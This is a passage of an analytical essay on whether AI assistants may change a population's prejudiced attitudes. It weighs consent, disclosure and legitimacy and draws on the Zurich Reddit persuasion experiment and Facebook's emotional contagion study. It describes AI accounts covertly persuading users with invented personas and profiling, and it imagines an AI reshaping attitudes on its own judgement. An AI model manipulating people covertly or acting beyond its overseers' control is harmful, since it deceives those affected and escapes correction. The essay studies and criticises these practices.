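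John Harris objected in 2011 that moral enhancement threatens the freedom to do wrong, and argued that there is no virtue in doing good when one has no choice. He also thought that racial aversion rests largely on false beliefs and so calls for education and reasoning rather than drugs. The trials of AI conversations only partly support that remedy, because facts changed people's beliefs much more than their feelings.

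Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are kind by nature are no less free than people who have to struggle to be kind, so someone made kinder by a treatment could still act for their own reasons. They also imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. They thought that protecting the victims could be worth the loss of some freedom. The machine would ignore minor wrongs, presumably including much everyday prejudice.

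Harris's objection is strongest against methods that people can't resist. A conversation that makes someone feel slightly warmer toward his neighbours still leaves him able to dislike them. Hidden arguments would too, but he wouldn't know that somebody was trying to change his opinions, so he couldn't object.

In 2019, Parker Crutchfield defended this kind of secrecy, arguing that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be covert. Compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, and in his view a covert programme would serve the values of public health, including liberty, equality and even autonomy, better than an open one. The argument has some appeal, because an open programme would have to find and force the people who refuse, while a covert one could let everybody get on with their lives.

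The argument is conditional, so anyone who rejects compulsion can ignore it. But even someone who accepts compulsion has good reason to reject secrecy. In a well-known 2002 statement of public health ethics, James Childress and colleagues say that officials who override people's liberty or other moral claims should explain and justify this to the public, which they can't do in secret. Secrecy also hides mistakes. The hormone oxytocin was once a popular candidate for moral enhancement because some experiments suggested that it increased trust. But in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group over others. If that result is right, a secret oxytocin programme might have made prejudice worse without the people taking it knowing they had anything to complain about.

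### Undoing an upbringing

A defender of covert influence could reply that the resident never chose his prejudice. He picked it up as a child from jokes and silences at the dinner table, and no one gave him reasons for it. If manipulation is wrong because it interferes with people's control over their own minds, then removing an attitude they acquired without that control might give them back some control.

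This argument is partly right, because it would be odd to protect an attitude from unreasoned influence if nothing else ever supported it. But most of us picked up our tolerance in the same way. If an unreasoned origin were enough to justify covertly removing an attitude, an operator with the opposite aim could use the same argument to make a tolerant resident hostile. The origin of an attitude also doesn't show how a person holds it now. Some residents will have thought about what they learned as children and kept it, rightly or wrongly.

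The argument also justifies less than its defender needs. Suppose a resident rates the minority at 40 on the thermometer but would have rated it at 50 without a hostile upbringing. Restoring what he lost would mean raising his rating to 50, but an assistant that maximises happiness would raise it to 70 if that made the city happier. No one can measure what his rating would have been with a different childhood, either. And if the assistant raises it to 50 by hidden means, he will have no better reason for his new attitude than he had for the old one. To give him back control, the assistant would have to show him where his dislike probably came from and let him decide whether to keep it.

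## Can a population consent to having its attitudes changed?

One resident can decide for himself whether to keep his dislike of the minority, but the developer would have to ask a million people. If they all agreed in advance, most complaints about manipulation would be much weaker. Medical researchers have long asked people to consent to things that might change them, and their rules are a reasonable place to start.

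### What consent needs

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by a US government commission, says researchers must give people the relevant information, make sure they understand it and leave them free to refuse. By long custom, participants may also withdraw at any time.

An assistant meant to soften a resident's feelings toward a group can easily tell him who wants the change, what methods it will use and how well they work. It is harder for him to understand how the change would affect him. Few people can picture being 3 degrees warmer toward a group the way most can picture a sore arm after a vaccination. The resident might vote for a hostel he now opposes, or fall out with friends who are still hostile to the group.

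How freely people can refuse to have their attitudes changed depends on what else they would lose by refusing. Their agreement means little if they would otherwise lose the software that writes their letters, or if it repeats the request every week until they give in.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. The resident can end a conversation whenever he likes, but he can't undo the warmth he has already gained toward the minority, and he may not want to. A drug that gives a trial patient headaches doesn't also make him mind them less, so he still has a reason to leave. But if the conversations succeed, the resident will like the minority better and see less reason to stop. A successful change of attitude can therefore prevent the second thoughts that would lead people to use their right to withdraw.

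One conversation is unlikely to do this. A resident who has warmed by 2 or 3 degrees is still much the same man who agreed to it, and most of the change will probably fade. The danger grows if the assistant repeats the conversations for years. The developer could let him set a limit at the start, such as an end date or a thermometer rating at which the assistant must stop. It could also pause the conversations for a couple of months and then ask whether he wants to continue. By then his attitude would be close to what it was before, but he would have some experience of the new one.

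### A forum that invited persuasion

If any population has agreed to have its attitudes changed, it is the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. They post their opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their minds.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts there without telling anyone. According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. For a random share of posts, a model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to that kind of person.

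Some accounts used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one comment written as a male survivor of statutory rape and another, written "as a Black man", that criticises the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals found it ironic that they had to lie to the software about this.

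According to the draft, 18% of the tailored replies and 17% of the untailored ones earned a delta, compared with 3% of human replies. A third version, trained on earlier winning comments, earned one 9% of the time. These figures leave out more than half of the posts, because users deleted them. A delta is also a public concession that may not last, and the invented biographies may explain some of the persuasion. Profiling people without their knowledge, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made no detectable difference to how often replies earned a delta.

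The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI-written comments but thought the topic important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

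Before the study, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the university formally warned the principal investigator but argued that the findings were too valuable to suppress. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

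The researchers' aim was defensible. People need to know how well AI can persuade outside the laboratory, and the researchers wanted platforms to build defences against it. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, but under rules that excluded AI, and nobody had told them that the survivor or the Black man might not exist. Agreeing to be persuaded doesn't mean agreeing to every persuader and method. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who ask first.

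Research ethics allows some studies without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, the question must be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge must be worth having. Researchers must then tell people what they did as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably made this study too risky to qualify. Hidden persuasion in the city would be even further from qualifying, because it would have no natural end after which to tell people, and open conversation is an alternative that works better.

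The people the AI impersonated also have a complaint. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which counts marginalised groups among those the researchers wronged, because the AI misrepresented them. Members of the city's minority could make the same objection if an assistant invented minority characters to win over their neighbours, even if the characters were likeable.

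### One word for every five people

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a much larger experiment, which Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Software hid some posts with positive words from one group's news feeds and some posts with negative words from another's, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The team then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

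When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 SD. Users who posted anything wrote about 200 words on average that week, so this was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Hiding negative posts made people's writing more cheerful by a similarly tiny amount. These figures may overstate the effect on mood, since people can match their friends' tone without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the effect was trivial, arguing that at Facebook's scale even 0.001 SD would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

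Publication caused an outcry, mostly about consent. According to the article, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. A complaint by EPIC, an American privacy group, alleged that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Facebook replied that the policy covered the experiment whether or not it mentioned research, as Vincent (2014) reports in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

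The journal's editor, Verma, did not retract the article, but worried in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Verma also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research. Cornell University, where Kramer's two co-authors worked or studied, had decided that its own rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

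In half of this experiment, the company hid gloomy posts, and people wrote a little more cheerfully. An assistant that maximises happiness might do roughly the same thing. The tiny effect did not reassure critics, and it shouldn't have, because nobody knew beforehand how small it would be. A company that doesn't have to ask permission when the effect is small may also not ask when it is large.

But the outcry may have made companies more secretive about their experiments. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* notes that some people think companies kept running such experiments and stopped talking about them, though the dispute may also have helped bring about an ethics review process inside Facebook. KevinMD (2014) points out that experiments a company runs for profit and never publishes get less scrutiny, though they are probably riskier for users and less useful to everyone else.

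### Substitutes for asking

The easiest way for the developer to get a million agreements is to put a clause in the terms of service. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) defends the Facebook study on similar grounds, arguing that users join voluntarily and give up some privacy for the benefits, as shoppers do with a loyalty card. The comparison works reasonably well for data, because most shoppers know that the card records what they buy, but they don't expect it to change how they feel about their neighbours.

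Few people read such terms, and nobody can accept the help with letters without also accepting the persuasion. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argues that experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. The developer could easily fix much of this by asking a separate yes-or-no question, as websites do about cookies. If it chooses to rely on a clause in the terms instead, it presumably expects many people to refuse.

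Hypothetical consent is a better-established justification. A doctor treats an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if she could, which is reasonable because nobody can ask her and most people want to live. Similarly, the developer might apply Harsanyi's test and argue that a calm, informed resident would want to be less prejudiced. But unlike the doctor, the developer can check its assumption by asking the residents, and if they refuse, their actual refusal should count for more than an imagined agreement.

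It is also unclear which version of a resident the developer imagines agreeing. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not accept the usual picture of ideal choice, in which they have full information and plenty of time. Some feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, so a resident could refuse to be bound by what a calmer version of himself would say.

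People may approve of a change in their attitudes afterwards, just as many adults are glad that their parents made them learn to swim, but the change can itself produce the approval. A trial could measure this effect. Suppose 70% of residents who have talked with the assistant approve of the programme, compared with 40% of a randomly chosen group who have only read a description of it. The programme caused the 30-point difference, though some of it may come from people learning what the conversations are like. If approval stayed at 70% after the extra warmth had faded, learning would be the more likely explanation. If it fell back to 40%, the developer should not treat the earlier approval as consent.

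A majority vote seems more promising, because cities already make decisions about people's bodies this way. Many add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, though some residents object. Houses on the same pipe get the same water, so the city can't let each household choose, and a public decision is probably the fairest method available. A person's prejudice also harms others far more than their bad teeth do, which seems to strengthen the case for deciding together.

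However, an assistant can talk to one resident and not his neighbour, so the city doesn't need to decide for both. Drinking fluoridated water also doesn't change people's opinion of fluoride. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, after decades in which many of their residents drank the treated water. A programme designed to change attitudes might change the views of the voters who decide whether to renew it. If the city rejected such a programme by 51% to 49%, a pilot scheme that persuaded 2% of voters to switch sides could reverse the result.

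In the imaginary district, 6,000 of the 10,100 residents dislike the minority. They could vote to reject the programme, or to have the assistant teach the minority not to mind being disliked. If they were outvoted, they still would not have consented. Whether a government may sometimes act without people's consent is a separate question about its authority.

Franklin and colleagues suggest paying attention to meta-preferences, which are what people want their own preferences to be. The resident who is ashamed of flinching at his neighbours has one. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. He may be happy to be won over by a good argument or a new friend, but not by hidden repetition. The assistant could ask about both and save the answers as a setting that lists which attitudes it may try to change, and how.

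This is the best of the substitutes because it uses the person's own standards and lets him reject a method without rejecting the aim. But it doesn't permit the assistant to try to change the attitudes of residents who are content with their hostility. Other residents will have only a faint wish to be more tolerant, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. An assistant could also create this wish by telling people often enough that they would like to be more open-minded, so the developer should ask residents what they want before any persuasion starts.

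### Does telling people spoil the effect?

The trials suggest that persuasion keeps much of its effect on people who know about it, so a person could give informed consent to it and still be persuaded.

Telling people that a message came from AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved their views by 9.7 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. A label might therefore have harmed the Zurich researchers' study less than they feared, though the forum's rules would still have excluded their comments.

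Disclosing a chatbot's aim matters more than disclosing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent AI label it rose by 13.1, probably because nearly everyone had recognised the chatbot anyway. When people also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they did not leave early.

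*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a warning reduced persuasion by a similar amount, 48%, across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that AI systems can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Telling some people which side the AI would take made no further difference. The warning did not detectably reduce their trust in AI generally.

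An assistant that disclosed its persuasive goal might lose less than half of its effect. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed included an order to hide that goal, which would make people suspicious, and Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned manipulation. Neither team tested effects on prejudice. If disclosure halved the 0.12 SD effect of AI canvassing about immigrants, the remaining 0.06 SD would be about 1.3 degrees on the American thermometer, just short of the 1.4 that the district needed. Openness would still be the better choice, because even half the effect of the open conversation about basic income would be about five times that of eight weeks of hidden arguments.

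A developer that is open may also lose some goodwill. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about, then imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them. On seven-point scales, people rated outreach meant to persuade about 0.8 points more threatening to their freedom, and about half a point less acceptable, than outreach meant to inform. Using a chatbot instead of a human made the outreach less acceptable by a similar amount and damaged the organisation's reputation.

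Yet the chatbot did not make people less willing to take part. Willingness was low for humans and chatbots alike, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The campaign was always on the opposing side, as the assistant would be for a hostile resident. People only imagined the contact, so real refusals could be more or less common. Still, a developer that judged its programme only by how many people took part could miss that residents resented being asked.

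### People who want to change

Some people would welcome an offer to help change their attitudes. The psychologist Patricia Devine treats prejudice as a habit that people can break if they want to. In 2012 she and her colleagues tested a training programme on 91 non-Black students. The trainees took a reaction-time test of racial bias and saw their scores, then learned how such bias can lead to discrimination. They also learned techniques to practise in daily life, such as noticing a stereotyped thought and replacing it, or finding out more about a person as an individual.

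Over 12 weeks the trainees' automatic bias fell, especially among those already concerned about discrimination. A 2017 replication with 292 students did not confirm that benefit, because bias fell in the control group too. But the training did make people more concerned about discrimination. When the team contacted some of the students again two years later, those who had received the training were more likely to object on a public online forum to an essay endorsing racial stereotypes.

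Habit-breaking training fits the conditions of consent unusually well. Trainees know the aim, do most of the work themselves, and can stop practising if they change their minds. But it needs people who want to break the habit, and the most hostile residents are the least likely to want that. If 600 of the district's 6,000 hostile residents signed up and the training ended their hostility completely, hostility would fall by only a tenth, less than the seventh the district needed.

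Most volunteers would probably already be fairly friendly to the minority. Training them could still help the minority if they became more willing to speak up, as Devine's students did. A hostile resident who never agreed to talk with the assistant might then hear an objection from a friend and could argue back.

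## Who would have the authority to reshape a society's attitudes?

The most hostile residents won't ask for help, so a plan to change them needs some basis other than their consent. Making the city happier would not by itself give anyone the right to change them. Philosophers call the right to exercise power over other people legitimacy, and someone can lack it even if they are right about everything else, including whether the change would be good.

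If a fairly elected council sets a tax slightly too high, residents still have to pay it, and an accountant who broke into the council's computers to correct the rate would be doing wrong. Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate*, discusses Rawls's view that unjust rules can be legitimate and that rules we think more just can lack legitimacy.

### Being right and being in charge

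In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows what should be done ought to be in charge. He asks such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund supports this with an example about religion. Suppose that those who know the truth should rule, and that one religion is true and has consequences for politics. Then its believers should rule over everybody else, including people who sincerely doubt that the believers have any special knowledge. Most of us would refuse to live under that principle if we were the doubters, so we can't rely on it when we think we are the ones who know.

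The economist Bryan Caplan argued against Estlund in an online debate at Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan finds "because I know best" a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he argues that majorities often want to boss other people around, so economists who block a tariff are mostly protecting consumers from the majority. That is a fair point about a district where 6,000 hostile people could outvote 100. But protecting the 100 only requires stopping the majority from acting on its hostility, so Caplan's argument gives no one the right to change what the majority feels.

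Estlund gives no weight to objections that depend on believing that one's own race has a right to rule others, so a racist resident couldn't block the plan on that basis. Plenty of other people could object, though, including members of the minority who don't want a software company managing residents' feelings.

Estlund thinks authority comes from a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that does better than chance at finding the right answer. Fairness alone isn't enough, since even a coin flip is fair. His model is the jury trial. Within limits, a verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent. A developer's private opinion about which attitudes are harmful doesn't have this authority, even if it is a good opinion.

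### The case for authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a bigger role. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains Raz's two conditions for a legitimate authority. Obeying the authority must help people follow the reasons that already apply to them better than judging for themselves would. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding it for oneself. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want a well-run club, the board knows more about running one, and hardly any members need to decide for themselves whether to allow the toys.

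A resident of the city already has good reason to judge his neighbours by their conduct. The assistant meets the first condition if it would help him do that better than he would by relying on his own impressions. The second condition is much harder to meet, because deciding how to feel about one's neighbours seems more like choosing friends than regulating a marina. Raz's kind of authority also works by telling people what to do. The yacht owner can obey the ban and still think it silly, but an assistant that changes a resident's feelings gives him no instruction to obey or disobey.

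Placani focuses on another of Raz's requirements, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Hidden steering fails this requirement. Open steering may fail it too, because residents would have to recognise who the experts on attitudes are. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, notes that political questions are often too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise. Researchers still disagree, for example, about how much good ordinary contact between groups does. *Authority and Expertise* adds that citizens of a diverse society may have reason to follow different experts, or none. Hostile and friendly residents would probably choose different experts.

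A democracy can make the narrower claim that it may defend the attitudes it depends on. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls includes the political virtues among the ideas of the good that a liberal theory can use. He meant virtues of fair cooperation, such as tolerance and a sense of fairness. Rawls thought a state could encourage them, for instance by discouraging racial discrimination, provided it respected freedom of speech and conscience.

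In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, Brettschneider goes further and argues that the state has a duty to criticize racist views while protecting people from punishment for expressing them. In *Virginia v. Black*, the US Supreme Court protected the burning of a cross at a Ku Klux Klan rally where nobody was singled out as a target. On Brettschneider's view, officials should then explain that the right to free speech rests on the equal citizenship that the Klan rejects, because people may otherwise mistake protection for approval.

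Brettschneider limits both the methods the state may use and the views it may condemn. The state may not use any method that violates basic rights, and citizens must remain free to reject its message. The state should condemn only views that are hostile to free and equal citizenship, or that no one could plausibly reconcile with it. Opposing affirmative action doesn't qualify, because people can oppose it in the name of equality. Neither does a habit of never paying for dinner with a friend, which is unfair but doesn't threaten anyone's citizenship.

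These limits would rule out most of what the city's assistant is meant to do. The state could argue with a resident who thinks the minority shouldn't vote or rent flats, but it couldn't try to change the feelings of one who accepts their equal rights and simply doesn't like them. A rating of 40 on a feeling thermometer doesn't distinguish between these two residents, so a government that followed Brettschneider couldn't make raising the average rating its goal.

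The limit on methods may also have a gap, because Brettschneider defines coercion as threatening people with a sanction, and an assistant that steers people by emotion or repetition threatens nobody. Fox (2016) objects that Brettschneider is not sensitive enough to the dangers of non-rational persuasion. This matters more for a chatbot than for a court opinion, which few racists will read. Brettschneider insists that citizens be free to reject the message, which they can't do if they don't know about it, and so could reply that hidden steering violates freedom of conscience.

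Governments already shape attitudes on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that institutions treat teaching fairness and tolerance as a core responsibility, and that public health programmes try to change people's taste for cigarettes. Hardly anyone thinks schools should be neutral about bullying a classmate for his religion. So trying to change an attitude is not illegitimate in itself.

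### The case against

Many liberals think that the rules people live under must be acceptable to all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces this to the idea that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority. Friendliness to one's neighbours might pass this test, since most religions and philosophies recommend it. But the assistant's actual goal, to maximise total happiness, would fail, because a resident who puts duty or salvation above happiness has no reason to accept it.

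The best reply is that this demand applies to force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes coercion as the standard object of public justification, and Rawls wrote that "political power is always coercive power". An assistant that only talks doesn't coerce anybody. This reply works well for open conversation but badly for hidden steering, which in one way gives people less choice than a threat does. A resident who faces a fine can decide to pay it and carry on, but he can't decide how to respond to an influence he doesn't know about.

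Some liberals also want the state to stay neutral between its citizens' views. Brettschneider answers that neutrality is a way of respecting people as equals, so the state needn't be neutral about equality. His argument seems right, though it applies only to the attitudes that equal citizenship depends on.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even a false one makes people defend the truth rather than hold it as a dead dogma. A hostile resident may wrongly blame the minority for a two-month wait at the local clinic, but the wait is real, and if an assistant soothed him, the city might not hear a useful complaint. Experts also make mistakes about which attitudes are healthy. American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so an assistant that followed expert opinion in 1960 might have treated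 tolerance of gay people as an error to correct.

Mill's objection, however, was to silencing people. As Brettschneider notes, he thought it acceptable to remonstrate with people, reason with them or persuade them, and his argument needs people who will speak up against false opinions. On this view, an assistant that argues openly for the minority adds one more voice to the debate. But the same assistant would be making that argument in a million private conversations. Mill feared the pressure of prevailing opinion as well as the law, and a single assistant could create a prevailing opinion without silencing anyone.

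Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if the assistant made no mistakes. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) develops the Roman idea that a slave is unfree even if his master lets him do whatever he wants, because he still acts only with the master's permission. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. In Pettit's modern example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to. Pettit denies that the latitude this worker has is liberty.

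Pettit counts deceiving people and manipulating how they see their options as interference. People can also be dominated without knowing it. A company that could adjust residents' feelings whenever it liked would therefore dominate them, even if it never used the power or used it only for kindness. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* compares someone with this kind of power to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them. Pettit also repeats Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner doesn't free himself by learning to enjoy prison. By the same reasoning, teaching the minority not to mind hostility would leave them just as exposed to it.

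A defender of the assistant could answer that it lacks a master's power. Eight weeks of hidden arguments barely moved people's attitudes, and Pettit accepts that people may not need protection from trivial interference. This is a good answer for a single resident today, but a poorer one for the whole city, where a small shift could decide a close vote. It will also weaken if hidden persuasion improves.

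The other reply is that the majority may already dominate the minority. A tenant who must stay on good terms with a hostile landlord depends on the landlord's will. Pettit thinks the state should protect people from this dependence, so that they are secure enough to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He doesn't object to a powerful protector if the people it protects control its power, so it matters who would give the assistant its instructions.

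### Three possible controllers

| | Elected government, acting openly | Company | AI acting on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do residents help choose the aim? | Yes, by voting | No | No |
| Can they see what it is doing? | Yes, if it publishes the instructions | Only as far as the company or the law allows | Only if someone can inspect it |
| Can they stop it? | Yes, through elections, courts and protest | Each can leave, but the programme continues | Only if someone can switch it off |

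The government has the best claim of the three if it keeps to the restrictions in the first column. Pettit thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. They must be able to choose their representatives and challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. The rule of law must also stop officials from treating similar cases differently.

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" of whether such a system works. Someone who learns that the state will build a prison near his house should have reason to think he was just unlucky, and that the decision didn't depend on officials' hostility or indifference to people like him. A hostile resident could probably see an open campaign for equal treatment that way, because he lost an argument and can keep making his case. If he found out that officials had been quietly adjusting his opinions, he would have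 good reason to think they had stopped treating him as a citizen whose objections count.

An elected government could still misuse the assistant. It might first have the assistant argue for equal citizenship and later have it argue for the government's re-election. Publishing the assistant's instructions would help journalists and opponents catch this, and letting a court strike out instructions that go beyond equal citizenship would help more.

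People don't need authority to argue with each other. Newspapers try to change attitudes although nobody elects their editors, and a company whose assistant openly invites residents to discuss the minority is mostly exercising the same freedom. But newspaper readers generally know the paper's politics and can buy another one, a choice residents don't have when their assistant's instructions are secret.

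The assistant's popularity does not show that the company has this authority either. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes legitimate authorities from merely effective ones, which claim a right to rule that enough people go along with. Millions of satisfied users show at most that the company is effective. A dissatisfied user can leave, but he can't stop the assistant from talking to his neighbours, and a member of the minority has to live with the results even if she has never used the product.

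The company also can't escape responsibility by saying that the model made the choice. Kanwal and Tran's mathematical account of how AI changes people represents the AI's action separately from the structure of the interaction, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions decide that structure. So even if the model learned by itself which story to tell, people at the company decided that it would raise the subject at breakfast and keep no record.

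An AI that decided for itself would have no shares to sell and no election to win. Even if it really did know better than any official what would make the city happy, Estlund's question would still apply. Mill, who thought the wiser person's opinion deserved more weight, saw the practical obstacle: "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is." Residents can't confirm that the AI is wiser by watching it succeed if part of its success is changing their standards.

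Pettit's account fits rule by an AI better than that of Niko Kolodny, a philosopher whose views Pettit's paper discusses. Kolodny thinks the main political evil is subordination, or ranking below someone else, and that this can happen only between natural persons. If so, an AI acting alone would subordinate nobody, and being governed by it might seem less humiliating than being governed by other people. But an AI that nobody can check has the same power over residents whether or not they see it as their superior, and they no longer even have officials they could vote out.

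Under Raz's theory, the AI could still have a legitimate role as an adviser. A resident who has found its advice on his neighbours reliable may reasonably defer to it, as he would to a good doctor, and may stop when he likes. The AI would have that standing only with people who chose to consult it, so it would have no authority over the city.

### Approval that the programme produced

Suppose the government takes the best of these routes and lets residents vote every four years on whether to continue the programme. It would then be claiming legitimacy from approval that the assistant helped to produce, so the more successful the programme is at changing attitudes, the weaker the vote is as evidence of its legitimacy.

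The same problem appears in engineering, where Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI may change someone. One of them, which they call reflective endorsement, looks at everything that happens to the person from start to finish (τ) and asks how dissatisfied he is with it when he judges by the preferences he ends up with (θ_T). That dissatisfaction must stay below some limit ε:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

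This limit would rule out an assistant that leaves people with many regrets. Like the "final" standard in the earlier comparison of eight, it would allow one that changed people so thoroughly that they had no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in knowledge and protected from manipulation, and preventing such changes would depend mostly on those other limits. Someone also has to choose ε, and the mathematics doesn't determine who that should be.

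Officials could make the vote fairer by fixing its terms before the programme starts and, as with a single resident's consent, by pausing the conversations long before polling day. But the pause helps only because the effect fades, which means the programme has failed to change attitudes for long. If it did produce lasting friendliness, a pause would not undo it, and the vote would prove little because the programme would still be influencing voters.

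The circularity is also a matter of degree. A programme that made residents friendlier to the minority would affect the vote indirectly, by changing what they care about. The circularity would be far worse if the assistant also praised the programme or answered questions about how to vote on it. Approval means more if opponents had a real chance to argue their side to the same people.

Schools face much the same objection. They teach children to value tolerance and democracy, and those children grow up to approve of the schools that taught them. Few people conclude that this approval is worthless. One reason is that children have to get their values from somewhere and don't yet have settled opinions for a teacher to override. The city's assistant would be trying to change the attitudes of people who already have opinions.

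A school is also only one of many influences on a child. Children hear from several dozen teachers, who disagree with each other and with the parents, as well as from friends, employers and perhaps a church. If one teacher is a bigot, others can correct for it. An assistant with a single set of instructions would repeat any mistake with everyone at once. Mill thought a state-controlled education should exist, if at all, "as one among many competing experiments", because a single system would mould people to be alike. By that standard, the objection is also a serious one against schools in a country with one compulsory curriculum and no alternatives.

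Schools are also easier to hold accountable than the assistant. Parents can read the textbook and complain to the head teacher, but no one else is present when the assistant talks to a resident. Independent auditors could examine a sample of conversations, which would narrow the difference but reduce privacy somewhat.

The assistant's influence may be easier to reverse than a school's. Twelve years of schooling shape people in ways they can't easily undo as adults, whereas most of the effect of AI persuasion seems to fade within months. An operator could also withdraw a bad instruction in an afternoon, though it could add one just as quickly.

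### The reversal test

A simple way to check a rule about changing attitudes is to write it without naming the attitudes, then consider how someone with the opposite views could use it. "Whoever controls the assistant may change attitudes that they judge to be prejudiced" sounds attractive if the controller wants the majority to like the minority. The rule gives the same permission to a later controller who thinks the minority is dangerous and that people who defend it are prejudiced against the majority. AI persuasion would also work for that controller, since it can push people's beliefs in either direction.

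This is Estlund's religious example in another form. The test is whether people could find out what a bad controller was doing and limit the damage. It doesn't require a rule to produce good results under that controller. Almost any power would fail that requirement, including the police, which we still want even though a cruel government will use them cruelly. If a hostile government argued openly against the minority, residents could refuse to listen, answer back and vote it out, but if it secretly steered their attitudes, most of them wouldn't know there was anything to resist.

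The test also doesn't treat both views as equally good. Someone can be certain that the minority deserves friendship and still want a rule that is safe when other people are in charge. Brettschneider's limits are fairly safe in this sense, because equal citizenship is a narrower and more public standard than "prejudice". But Brettschneider mentions white racists who claim that they only want equal treatment for whites, and a government of such people would apply the standard in its own way.

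A utilitarian who cares only about results has a reason to use the test as well, because a rule will outlast the first person who uses it. In the imaginary district, removing 17% of the hostility was worth 1,190 units of happiness, and a round of conversations cost 600, a net gain of 590. If a hostile controller added 17% instead, the same arithmetic gives a loss of 1,190 plus the 600, or 1,790. With friendly controllers in charge for a share *p* of the time, the rule breaks even when

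590*p* = 1,790(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.75.
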